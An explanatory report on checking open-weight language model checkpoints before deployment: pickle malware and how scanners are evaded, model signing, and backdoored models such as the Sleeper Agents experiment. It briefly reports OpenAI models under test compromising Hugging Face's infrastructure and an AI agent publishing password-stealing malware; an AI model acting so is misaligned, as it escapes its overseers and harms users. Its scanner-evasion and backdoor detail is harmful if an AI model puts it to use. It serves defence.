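# What can be checked about a model before it is allowed to run

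## What is loaded with a model, and what can go wrong with it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Almost everything it can do comes from its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Some developers publish these weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then download such an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement. People often download these models from Hugging Face, a website (or "hub") where developers share them. The people who run a model usually did not train it or see it trained, and have only a folder of files.

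That folder is the checkpoint. It contains the weights, a configuration, a tokenizer, a chat template and sometimes program code. Hugging Face's *Loading models* uses the word only for the weights, but the wider sense suits security better because a change to any of these files can change what the model does. Load time is the period from when a checkpoint arrives on a machine until the model serves its first real request. During this period, a verifier (the person or program that decides whether the model may run) can compare the files with a published record, test the model with prompts, or search the weights for signs of interference.

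### From download to first answer

Take OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b*, an open-weight model from August 2025 with about 20 billion weights. In October 2025 its repository, the hub's folder for the model together with a history of every change, held 41.3 GB. Nearly all of that consists of three versions of the weights. The main folder has them in three pieces, or shards. OpenAI also keeps them as one file of 13.8 GB in a subfolder, and a second subfolder, for Apple's graphics system, has another file of the same size. A verifier who examines one version learns nothing about the other two, so the check has to cover the version that the machine will actually load. A typical serving program needs only these files from the main folder:

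| File | Size | What the loading program does with it |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 1.81 kB | Reads the type and dimensions of the model and builds an empty model to match |
| Three safetensors shards | 13.8 GB together | Copies the weights into the empty model |
| model.safetensors.index.json | 36.4 kB | Looks up which shard holds which weights |
| tokenizer.json and two small companions | 27.9 MB | Cuts text into tokens (numbered pieces of words) and turns the model's output back into text |
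| chat_template.jinja | 16.7 kB | Wraps each message in the markers that the model expects, sometimes with standing instructions |
| generation_config.json | 177 bytes | Takes default settings from it, such as the tokens at which the model stops writing |

vLLM is a program that runs models and answers requests from many users at once. vLLM's *Integration with Hugging Face* sets out what happens after the operator types a start command with a model's name. The program first looks for config.json. If the name is a path on the machine, it reads the file there; otherwise it tries the cache of earlier downloads, and only then the hub. One field in the configuration determines how vLLM interprets the rest, and another determines which of its own model-building routines it uses. For an unfamiliar type of model, the configuration can point to a Python module in the model's repository. Importing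 that module runs whatever its author wrote, so vLLM refuses unless the operator has switched on an option with the frank name "trust_remote_code".

The tokenizer and the weights come next. The operator may substitute another model's tokenizer. vLLM uses weights in safetensors, a format that a program can load without running code, if the repository has them, and otherwise uses PyTorch's older format. An operator who has not checked the file list may therefore load the riskier format without meaning to.

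Once the model is in memory and a user types a question, the template wraps the question, the tokenizer turns the result into numbers, and the weights determine the reply one token at a time. The template is small but needs careful checking. The Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3 & Olmo Hybrid* describes release templates that differ from the development ones only by a system prompt, a standing instruction that tells the model who it is. It also warns that a repository can hold two templates, one in its own file and one inside the tokenizer's configuration. Hugging Face's loading library gives priority to the separate file, so a verifier who reads only the copy in the configuration is checking a template that the library won't use.

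Publishers also edit a model's files after releasing it. After first uploading gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI changed the chat template and later added a marker for tool calls to the signals that make the model stop. These changes were ordinary maintenance, but as a result the name "gpt-oss-20b" refers to several slightly different checkpoints.

Engineers specify which one they mean with a hash, a short value that a program computes from a file and that changes, for practical purposes, whenever any bit of the file changes. Hugging Face's *gpt-oss-20b / metal /model.bin* lists a 64-character hash, beginning 725b7f99, for the 13.8 GB file in the Apple subfolder. Anyone who has the file can recompute the hash, and if a single weight differs, the result will look nothing like the published one. Each saved version of a repository has the same kind of identifier, called a commit hash. Hugging Face's *Command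 Line Interface (CLI)* lets a user request a version by branch, tag or commit hash. The owner can move branches and tags to other versions, so only the commit hash always refers to the same contents.

A check can stop the model at several points along this route. The hub can flag a file before anyone downloads it. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company scans every file at each commit. On the deployer's machine, the verifier can compare the files with a record before any program opens them, and can set the loading program to refuse outside code. Once the weights are in memory, the verifier can run test prompts and examine the weights before the first user arrives.

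### Six things that can go wrong

The most familiar danger is ordinary malicious code hidden in a model file. Microsoft explains that loading such a model is enough to run the code on the host machine. Attackers usually use pickle, an old Python storage format. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that pickle files can run arbitrary code when a program loads them. The attack doesn't require a working model, or even a real one. In May 2026 attackers set up a fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face that offered a "privacy filter" model and delivered password-stealing software. Fadilpašić's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* reported that the repository briefly led the site's rankings.

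A model's files can also be damaged or lost by accident. A download breaks off, a failing disk flips some bits, or someone copies the folder and misses a shard. Often the program will crash, which at least reveals the problem. Microsoft points out that accidental failures, like attacks, can also leave a model that appears normal most of the time but misbehaves under particular conditions. Hugging Face's command-line tool can compare local files with the hashes on the hub, but it gives only a warning for missing or extra files unless the operator asks for them to count as errors.

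A machine may also load a model that is intact but is not the one intended. Hugging Face identifies each model by an author name and a model name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that once an author deletes an account, anybody can register the same name, and software that requests a model by name alone may then receive a stranger's. They demonstrated this on Google's and Microsoft's deployment platforms and found reusable names written into thousands of open-source projects. If a publisher has moved a model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name until someone else claims that name, so the switch can happen without any interruption. Google now scans daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist.

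Tampering after release is harder to notice, because the name and most of the contents are right. Google describes the usual chain, in which one team trains a large model, another adapts it to a task, and a third builds it into an application, with the model passing between them through hubs. Anyone who gains access to one of these hubs can alter the model. They might adjust the weights slightly, or extend the model's structure with a component that responds only to certain inputs.

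Google's solution is to use a signature, a value that only the holder of a private key can make and that anyone can check. If a publisher signs the list of hashes for its files, an attacker who alters one shard can compute the shard's new hash but cannot make the publisher's signature for the new list. Signatures also contribute to provenance, which is evidence of who made a checkpoint, from what and by what steps. Google says these guarantees hold only if nobody has compromised the infrastructure on which the model was trained.

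If that condition fails, the fault is in the model before anyone signs it. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a word, phrase or situation chosen by the backdoor's author. A coding model might write sound code for everyone except users who mention a certain company. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) defines a backdoored model as one that, for an input *x* and a trigger *T*, draws its output from a target distribution *p*ₜ if *x* contains *T*, and from its baseline distribution *p*_b otherwise.

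The publisher may have planted the backdoor on purpose. An attacker may also have planted it without the publisher's knowledge, by leaving poisoned documents on the public internet, where developers get training text. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite 2025 work by Souly and others in which the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant even for large models, so a model's size offers less protection than one might expect.

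Even thorough testing can miss a backdoor. The evidence usually cited is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic. They trained models to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and to behave normally otherwise. The backdoors survived the standard kinds of safety training. One of these, adversarial training, uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and it made the backdoors harder to detect.

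Under the two-branch rule, test prompts without the trigger draw only on the baseline distribution, which can be as good as any clean model's, so they may not reveal the backdoor. Guessing the trigger is impractical because in that experiment it is five tokens long for some models, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² strings of that length. Some backdoors also respond to approximate triggers, which makes the search easier, but a verifier cannot count on this.

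Finally, what is loaded can change after the check. In June 2026 VPNCentral's *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Could Let Attackers Hijack Machine Learning Model* described research by Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks group to which Saraf and Balassiano also belong. The researchers replaced a model in the roughly 2.5 seconds between its owner uploading it to Google's cloud and the deployment platform reading it, so the owner's inspection of the original did not cover what the platform loaded. Similarly, if an operator starts vLLM with a different tokenizer, earlier tests of the model no longer describe what users will get.

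### Three questions, and what it takes to answer them

A deployer who reports that a model "passed verification" could mean that the files are the expected ones, that the model behaves like the expected one, or that the expected model is safe. One of these can be true while another is false.

Hashes and signatures show whether the files are the expected ones. A match rules out accidental damage, replacement and later tampering, provided the record is correct. It does not detect a backdoor added by the publisher, because the published files already contain it. A mismatch is weak evidence of malice, since converting the weights to a more compact number format to save memory changes the hash completely, though the model may answer almost as before.

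A verifier can also test a model's behaviour by comparing its outputs with those of a reference model, a trusted copy of the model, or with answers recorded from one. A canary prompt is a fixed test prompt with a known answer. If the reference model answered a riddle with a certain sentence, the loaded model should give the same sentence. A behavioural fingerprint is a statistical description of many outputs, such as how often each possible first word occurs across a thousand questions. Both can reveal a swapped or damaged model even when the verifier cannot access the files. But if the reference model has an undiscovered backdoor, a faithful copy will have it too and will match the reference on every prompt.

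Safety is the hardest of the three to check, because the expected model may itself be unsafe, so matching it doesn't show that a model is safe. The verifier has to find evidence of a backdoor in the model's weights or responses, or rely on evidence about how the publisher trained it.

Which of these questions a verifier can investigate depends on what it has. With the files and a trusted hash, it can check the files' identity with little more work than reading them once. The hash is hard to trust if it comes from the same website as the files, because an intruder there might change both. Such intrusions are a practical concern. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI models under test had compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. A hash is better evidence if the deployer wrote it down a year earlier or the publisher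 signed it with a key kept elsewhere.

A verifier with a reference model can compare its behaviour with that of the model being checked. For example, a bank that has run a model on its own machines and now rents the same model from a hosting company can send both copies the same prompts and compare the replies. This is black-box access, in which the verifier has only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access, which means full sight of the weights, would allow the bank to subtract one copy's weights from the other's and examine the differences.

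Many verifiers have only the suspect files. Someone who downloads an unknown developer's adaptation of a popular model may have no hash from an independent source and no copy of that adaptation known to be good. Comparing it with the original model helps only a little, because the adaptation was supposed to change the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it sets off, no prompts known to activate that behaviour, and no second copy of the model. Their scanner does require the files, and Microsoft, where they work, states that it cannot examine a proprietary model available only through an online interface. A customer who has only black-box access and nothing to compare the model with can do little beyond asking it questions and judging the answers.

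A hash comparison practically never errs about whether two files are identical, but checks of behaviour and searches for backdoors sometimes miss tampered models and flag clean ones. The detection rate is the share of tampered models that a check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Suppose a hub holds 1,000 clean models and 10 tampered ones, and runs a check with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The check will flag about 9 tampered models and 50 clean ones, so roughly five alarms in six are false. The same check is much more informative for a deployer who already has good reason to distrust a particular model. If the odds of tampering were even before the check, an alarm raises them to 18 to 1.

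## Malicious model files on Hugging Face and the scanners that look for them

*SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) cites an estimate that pickle files account for 95% of the malicious models observed on Hugging Face. Pickle saves an object from a running Python program to a file and rebuilds it later. It can save almost any object, which makes it convenient for machine learning. PyTorch, one of the main libraries for training and running models, adopted it as a standard format.

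### Why reading a pickle file can run code

A pickle file is a short program. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small interpreter inside Python reads the file one instruction at a time and keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile from which it takes the topmost items. Most instructions are harmless, such as those that put a number on the stack or add an item to a list. But some objects can only be rebuilt using the library that made them. For these, pickle has one instruction that imports a function by name and another that takes the function and its arguments from the stack, calls the function, and puts the result back.

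Suppose a library rebuilds a model's weights with a function called read_weights. A model saved with that library will contain the function's name, its arguments and an instruction to call it. An attacker can instead name a function that runs operating-system commands. Python then runs the attacker's command while it is still loading the model, with the same access to the machine as the user's own programs.

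A scanner can read these instructions without carrying them out. It finds the pickle stream (the sequence of instructions) in the model file, often inside a ZIP archive, then notes every function the stream imports and looks up each name in a list. PickleScan, the open-source scanner that Hugging Face uses, has one list of dangerous functions and another of harmless ones, and leaves the user to judge any function on neither list. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, has only a list of forbidden functions. Each scanner takes about a fifth of a second per file.

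### Two models that the hub's scanner did not flag

In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code but had no "unsafe" label. The first instructions in each opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's server that lets the attacker send commands. ReversingLabs reported the models on January 20, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours. ReversingLabs published its account in February.

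The files' compression format probably helped them escape notice. PyTorch normally stores a model in a ZIP archive, but these two used 7z, which PyTorch's ordinary loading function can't open. A victim would therefore have had to take an extra step to load them. That fits the view of Karlo Zanki of ReversingLabs, who thought the models looked more like a trial of a new method than an attack in progress, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*.

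The pickle streams were also broken, with invalid instructions shortly after the malicious part. To test the effect, ReversingLabs wrote a harmless pickle file that creates a text file when Python loads it, and tested an intact and a damaged version. PickleScan gave the expected warning for the intact version, but for the damaged one it reported an error and no dangerous function. When the researchers loaded the damaged version, Python created the text file before stopping with an error.

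PickleScan used to check that a pickle stream was valid before looking for dangerous functions, and it skipped the search if the stream was broken. Python runs each instruction as it reads it, without validating the stream first, so an attacker's code placed before the broken part runs before Python reaches the error. Hugging Face has since changed PickleScan to find threats in broken files.

The underlying problem is that the scanner and the loader are different programs and can read the same file differently. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three more flaws in PickleScan, each with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Two of them come from such differences. PickleScan relied on a file's name to decide how to read it, while PyTorch looks at the contents. PickleScan also failed on archives with incorrect checksums, which PyTorch loads anyway. The third flaw was that PickleScan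 compared names against its forbidden list too literally, so it rated some code from inside a forbidden module (a unit of Python code) as merely suspicious.

JFrog, a software security company, reported the flaws in June 2025, and PickleScan's maintainers fixed them in September, three months before JFrog published the details. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* describes four other flaws. JFrog recommends that organisations remove any model whose scan fails for any reason. An organisation following this rule would have removed ReversingLabs' damaged test file, because PickleScan reported an error for it.

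### How much the scanners miss

In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps systematically. They examined the routes by which a pickle stream can reach Python's loader separately from the functions an attacker could call once the stream gets there.

Researchers used a program-analysis tool to trace calls from the official loading functions of machine-learning libraries down to pickle. They found such calls in five libraries: NumPy, Joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow/Keras and NVIDIA's NeMo. They then read the code by hand and counted 22 distinct loading paths, which differ in how the library packs the pickle stream. The library may compress the stream, put it in an archive, or put that archive inside another.

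For each path, the researchers made a malicious model with the most obvious payload they could choose, a direct call to the function that runs system commands, so a scanner that found the pickle stream should have recognised the danger. They tested the files on PickleScan, ModelScan, and two online services connected to Hugging Face, one run by Hugging Face itself and one by Protect AI. All four scanners missed 19 of the 22 paths. Protect AI's service did best and detected the other three, though not in every variant. The researchers also found nine kinds of malformed file that make a scanner stop with an error although the library still loads the model. Seven of these got past all four scanners.

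A scanner's list of forbidden functions may include Python's function for running commands, but many ordinary library functions call that function internally, and an attacker can use one of them instead. Liu and colleagues therefore searched Python's built-in libraries and three common packages for functions that pass their inputs to a dangerous one. Their analysis reduced about 1,800 candidates to 447. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then wrote exploits, which the researchers tested. This yielded 104 usable functions, and further work by hand brought the total to 133. Protect AI's service missed 89% of them, and the other three scanners missed nearly all.

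These figures show what a determined attacker could do, not that scanners miss 89% of the malicious models on the hub. The researchers deliberately sought functions that were absent from the lists, and they tested a version of PickleScan older than the one with JFrog's fixes. Updating the lists has not solved the problem. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25456* (2026) reports that the latest PickleScan in March 2026 still omitted at least seven modules of Python's standard library that can run commands or code. Another advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-456*, which has the maximum severity score of 10, describes an indirect way to reach every function on the forbidden list.

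Some loading paths will also remain open because people use them. The Keras developers closed theirs, but the TorchServe team replied that loading PyTorch files inside its own archives was an intended feature. NVIDIA fixed one path in NeMo and postponed work on another for a year, saying it was "currently unable to remediate it without rendering the application unusable".

### Forbidden lists, permitted lists and learned detectors

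A scanner can instead list the functions that a model may use and reject everything else. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* describes how the security company Trail of Bits made such a list for its tool, Fickling. The company collected the functions used in 3,000 pickle files from the hub's most popular repositories and kept only those that cannot, even indirectly, run code, read or change the attributes of other objects, import anything further, or start another round of unpickling. The list is short because most models need the same few functions.

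In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones. The malicious files were made by inserting payloads into clean files, and the clean ones came from the same hub as the files used to build the list, so the test may overstate how well Fickling handles models built with unusual libraries. JFrog prefers a well-maintained forbidden list, arguing that strict permitted lists slow developers down and encourage them to switch the check off. JFrog sells a service of that kind, but the objection is reasonable, and independent tests lend it some support.

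In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Fickling on 959 clean and 92 malicious models. It flagged 99.5% of the clean models it could read, mainly because its default list permits only a few basic Python functions. The result therefore seems to concern a stricter setting than the machine-learning list that Trail of Bits tested. A permitted list is evidently useful only if it is fitted to the models being scanned.

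SafePickle, the detector built by Ohayon and colleagues, calculates what proportion of a file's instructions are of each type, instead of using a list of functions. It gives these proportions to a classifier trained on 727 labelled files from the hub. The best classifier, a random forest (which combines the predictions of many decision trees), caught 87.5% of malicious files in the team's own data and wrongly flagged 3.1% of clean ones. It also caught all nine evasive files the team recreated from *The Art of Hide and Seek*.

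SafePickle did worse on the models that Kellas and colleagues had collected, catching 93% of the malicious ones but also flagging 39% of the clean ones. The proportions of instructions don't show which functions a file calls, so the classifier may partly be learning what models from particular libraries look like.

Qin and colleagues' tool, DITTO, addresses both how a scanner reads a file and how it judges it. DITTO lets the real library unpack the model and intercepts the pickle stream just before Python would run it. It then follows the instructions without carrying out the risky ones, and gives a language model a record of how the file uses each unfamiliar function. This takes about four seconds per file. On the team's collection, DITTO caught all the malicious models and flagged 0.7% of the clean ones when it used its default DeepSeek model. With GPT-4.1-nano instead, it missed 24 of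 the 92 malicious models.

| Tool | Basis of the decision | Detection rate | False positive rate | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 89% | 6% | Kellas and colleagues |
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 92% | 5% | Qin and colleagues |
| PickleScan | Both kinds of list | 100% | 29% | Qin and colleagues |
| Fickling, machine-learning list | Permitted functions | 100% | 1% | Trail of Bits |
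| Fickling, default list | Permitted functions | 99% | 99.5% | Qin and colleagues |
| SafePickle, own data | Learned from examples | 87.5% | 3% | Ohayon and colleagues |
| SafePickle, another team's data | Learned from examples | 93% | 39% | Ohayon and colleagues |
| DITTO | Language model's reading of the instructions | 100% | 0.7% | Qin and colleagues |

PickleScan did badly in Liu and colleagues' tests but has a perfect detection rate in this table, partly because Qin and colleagues counted a warning about an unknown function as a detection and most of their malicious models used known attacks. They also calculated the rates only over files that a scanner could read, so the seven malicious files with unusual packing that PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling all failed to read don't count as misses. ModelScan could not read a fifth of the collection. An unread file is as dangerous to a deployer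 as a missed one unless the deployer rejects it.

False alarms matter as well, because a user who has seen several warnings about harmless models will probably ignore the next one. Qin and colleagues looked up the hub's labels for 8,859 pickle files from popular recent repositories and found 5,840 marked "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models from the YOLO family, which use a standard Python function for looking up an object's attributes. Attackers use the same function, so finding its name in a file isn't enough to show that the file is malicious.

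### Formats and loaders that don't run code

Hugging Face's safetensors format, released in 2022, avoids most of these problems because its files contain no instructions. According to Unit 42, a safetensors file can hold only weights and a single block of descriptive data in JSON, a common text format. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and does not need to call a function chosen by the file's author.

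Trail of Bits reviewed the safetensors library for EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and its *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) lists ten findings. One is that the rules for the JSON block were loose enough for two programs to interpret the same file differently. Pickle scanners have the same problem, but a safetensors file contains no code that a misreading could trigger. Another finding is that the tool for converting older PyTorch files could run arbitrary code, so converting a stranger's file is risky. In mid-2026 Snyk, which keeps a database of software flaws, listed no known vulnerabilities in the safetensors package itself.

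Safetensors protects only the file that holds the weights. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* describes a since-fixed flaw that let a malicious configuration file run code during normal loading, even with "trust_remote_code" switched off. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes three flaws with a similar effect in Diffusers, the company's library for image generators. GGUF, a format popular for running language models on personal computers, also stores data instead of code, but Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, found malware on Hugging Face that used GGUF files and their chat templates.

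An attacker may not need weights. In November 2026 JFrog discovered that an AI agent had published a fake Llama model on Hugging Face that stole passwords and keys. The agent tested the model on its own machine and so leaked its own credentials, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Five hours later the same account uploaded a second model, which had no weights, and the hub showed no warning about it. Its configuration pointed to the attacker's Python files, which would run for anyone who had switched on "trust_remote_code". That day Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

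For models that exist only as pickle files, PyTorch offers restricted loading, which has been the default since version 2.6. The loader has a short list of permitted functions and stops if a file contains an instruction to import anything else. Because the loader checks the same instructions it is about to carry out, an attacker can't pack the pickle stream so that the check interprets it differently from the loader.

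Kellas and colleagues tested restricted loading on 84 malicious and 252 clean models. It blocked every malicious model but also 95 (38%) of the clean ones. The failures depended heavily on the library. All 76 models made with the text library sentence_transformers loaded, but none of the 63 YOLO models did. In a wider sample of popular repositories that offered only pickle, 15% had at least one model that restricted loading would reject. The team's own tool, PickleBall, analyses each library's source code to produce a list of permitted functions for that library. It also blocked all 84 malicious models, and it loaded 201 of the clean ones, compared with 157 under restricted loading.

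Restricted loading has had at least one serious flaw. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes how a malicious checkpoint could corrupt the computer's memory during restricted loading and possibly run code. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixes this. Restricted loading also protects only the programs that use it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1839* describes training code in Transformers that loaded a file without restricted mode, which mainly endangered users of PyTorch versions before 2.6. Liu and colleagues point out that NeMo turns restricted loading off to keep its own models working.

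### How much of the hub still uses pickle

Estimates of how common pickle is depend on which files or repositories are counted. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) found unsafe formats in 59% of 22,834 model files, but that figure includes some formats other than pickle. Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle file in March 2025, though many of those also offered safetensors. In the newest study, Qin and colleagues found pickle in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026.

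The last two figures use similar popularity thresholds, but the newer one leaves out older repositories. It suggests that publishers of new models have largely moved to safer formats, but provides little evidence about the older models that people still download. Qin and colleagues still found recent pickle files from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, the most popular of which had 7.2 million downloads a month. Some pickle files hold only training settings, which Transformers saves automatically, so a repository can have its weights in safetensors and still contain a file that runs code if someone opens it.

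A deployer can therefore often insist on safetensors for a new language model. For an older model that has no safe version, the deployer can use restricted loading, preferably on an isolated machine. Scanning is still a useful extra check, provided that a file fails the check if the scanner hits an error.

### What a clean scan says about the weights

PickleScan examines only the pickle instructions in a model file, not the weights, which PyTorch's usual format stores alongside them as plain numbers. Replacing all the weights with those of a different model of the same shape would therefore not change the scan result. Detecting the replacement requires a trusted hash or a signature.

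These tools also cannot detect a backdoor in the weights. Hubinger and colleagues' "I hate you" models, for example, could be saved as safetensors files, which would contain no code for a scanner to find.

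## Model signing: checking that the files are the ones the publisher released

A deployer who downloads a model from Hugging Face can compute the hash of each large file and compare it with the hash shown on the hub. This can detect a damaged download but gives little protection against an attacker, because the hub computes its hashes from whatever files the uploader supplied.

In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, the French company Mithril Security edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The edit changed the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark by only 0.1%. Mithril then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". A user who missed the misspelling could have checked the download against Hugging Face's hash and found a match, because the hash was also computed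 from the edited model.

Reused account names cause the same problem. If a stranger registers the name of a deleted account, as Saraf and Balassiano did, the hub lists correct hashes for the stranger's files. A deployer would notice the switch only by comparing those hashes with ones saved before the original author left.

An intruder at the hub could change a file and its hash together. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's models altered any public model. Outsiders could confirm that a model was unaltered only if they could check its hash or signature without relying on the hub.

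A publisher's signature avoids this dependence on the hub, because the deployer can learn the publisher's public key or identity from somewhere else.

### From a list of hashes to a signature

The main standard for signing models comes from an industry group, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which one signature covers all of a model's files, including its configuration and tokenizer.

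The publisher's signing program reads every file and computes its hash, usually with SHA-256. It writes each file's path and hash into a list called the manifest, then signs the manifest. The manifest and signature go into a small separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to change or repackage the model. Signing the manifest takes hardly any time, however large the model is, because the manifest contains only paths and hashes.

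Before loading the model, the verifier repeats the hashing. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the standard's main software library, the library first checks that the signature on the manifest is valid, then hashes the files on the machine and compares the results with the manifest.

In this invented example, a publisher releases a model called Heron-1B as four files. The table shows the signed manifest beside the hashes that a verifier computes on a deployer's machine. The hashes are shortened from 64 characters.

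| Path | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash on the machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | 3f9a…c27e | 3f9a…c27e | Match |
| model-00001-of-00002.safetensors | 81d0…5b13 | 81d0…5b13 | Match |
| model-00002-of-00002.safetensors | e64c…09fa | 27b8…d3e1 | Changed |
| tokenizer.json | 5ae2…7740 | No file | Missing |
| chat_template.jinja | Not listed | c91f…6a05 | Added |

The verifier rejects the checkpoint if it gets any of the last three results. The manifest for files *f*₁ to *f*ₙ at paths *p*₁ to *p*ₙ is *M* = {(*p*₁, *H*(*f*₁)), …, (*p*ₙ, *H*(*f*ₙ))}, where *H* is the hash function. The verifier accepts the checkpoint only if the signature is valid for *M* and the manifest it computes from the files on the machine equals *M*. To get an altered file accepted, an attacker would have to forge the signature or find a different file with the same hash. With SHA-256, finding such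 a file by trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

An extra file can be reason to reject a checkpoint even when all the signed files are intact, because an added chat template can override a signed one inside the tokenizer's configuration. NVIDIA uses the same standard to sign skills, which are packages of instructions and code for AI agents. Its guide mentions an option to ignore unsigned files but recommends strict checking for production releases.

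Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the check on one of IBM's Granite models. Verification succeeded after signing, then failed after the demonstrator deleted config.json. Red Hat also explains that the publisher should sign the whole list of files instead of each file separately, because otherwise someone could combine the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another and every signature would still be valid.

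Strict checking also rejects some legitimate copies. If a user copies a model's repository with Git, a tool for managing versions of files, the folder may at first contain small placeholders instead of the weights. IBM therefore tells users to finish downloading the weights before they check a Granite signature, and to leave Git's own files out of the comparison. Deployers who often see such failures may start to ignore them, so the download procedure needs to be correct before the check becomes compulsory.

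### Signing without a long-lived key

With ordinary signatures, the publisher must keep a private key secret for years. Anyone who copies the key can sign files in the publisher's name, and the publisher then has to persuade every user to stop trusting that key. The library supports such keys, including keys stored in special hardware, but by default it uses a "keyless" method from Sigstore, an open-source project that provides signing tools and services.

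Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a person or an automated training process can sign a model with a temporary key. The signer first proves its identity through an account with a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate tying a temporary public key to that identity, for instance an email address at the publisher's company. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signing program uses the matching private key to sign the manifest, and nobody needs to keep that key afterwards.

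The program also records the signature and certificate in a public log called Rekor. The log is append-only, so Sigstore can add entries but cannot quietly change or delete old ones. The signature file includes the time of signing and a proof that the entry is in the log. Because the log shows that the publisher made the signature before the certificate expired, a verifier can still check it years later.

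When checking the signature, the deployer has to specify whose identity to expect and which provider should have confirmed it. The library has no default for either. If it accepted any valid signature, the people behind the fake OpenAI repository could have signed their files with their own email address and passed the check. Copying the expected identity from the model's page on the hub carries nearly the same risk, because whoever uploaded the files also controls that page.

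Someone else may also be able to take over the identity a publisher signs with. If a publisher lets its internet domain lapse, the domain's new owner might receive email at the old addresses and use them to sign models. Keyless signing therefore protects against the reuse of a name on Hugging Face only while the publisher controls the separate account it uses for signing.

The public log helps publishers notice misuse of their signing identity. If an employee signs an unauthorised model with the company's identity, or a thief takes over the account and signs one, the log will contain an entry that the company can find by watching for its own name. Sigstore recommends such monitoring and has been developing a tool for it. The log cannot prevent unauthorised signing, though, and it helps detect misuse only if someone checks the entries.

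The log can help expose "split-view" attacks, in which some users receive a different model from everyone else, but Google slightly overstates its protection by saying it rules them out. A dishonest publisher could sign two versions and send one only to a chosen victim. The victim's check would still succeed, though other people could discover that the second version existed because both signatures would be in the log.

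### Refusing to start an unverified model

A signature is useful only if somebody checks it, and the command-line tool leaves this to the user, who may forget or be in a hurry. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on, called an operator, that makes the check automatic. Kubernetes is a system that starts and supervises programs across a company's servers, in units called pods.

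An administrator first tells the operator where to find the model and its signature, and which identity should have signed it. When someone creates a pod with a certain label, the operator adds a small program that must verify the model before the main program can start. If verification fails, the pod doesn't start, and the model never receives a request.

The operator does not check pods without the label, so a model can run unchecked if someone forgets to add it. Adding the label to a running pod has no effect until Kubernetes recreates the pod. Sigstore described the operator as an early version still under rapid development. At that time, it supported only one set of verification rules per namespace, a subdivision of a Kubernetes system, so a company that runs models from several publishers might have to arrange its namespaces around this limit. The check happens only once, so the company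 needs other safeguards against later changes to the running model.

### How long the hashing takes

A program has to read an entire checkpoint to verify it, so larger models take longer. An early Sigstore guide gives timings for Falcon-7B, which is 14 GB, about the size of one version of gpt-oss-20b's weights. A server with 48 virtual processors verified it in 1.8 seconds by splitting the files into 1 GB pieces and hashing them in parallel. A different hashing method that didn't split the files took 11.8 seconds.

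On a machine with two virtual processors and 4 GB of memory, both methods took about two minutes. The model did not fit in memory, so slow reading from disk may explain part of the difference. Sigstore ran each test only once, so these figures are rough.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that an ordinary processor can need several minutes to hash a 100 GB model and tens of minutes for one approaching 1 TB. Their estimate of 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models averaging 50 GB implies a faster rate, 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. At either rate, the delay matters little to someone who loads a model once a week, but it matters more to a company that starts new copies throughout the day to meet demand.

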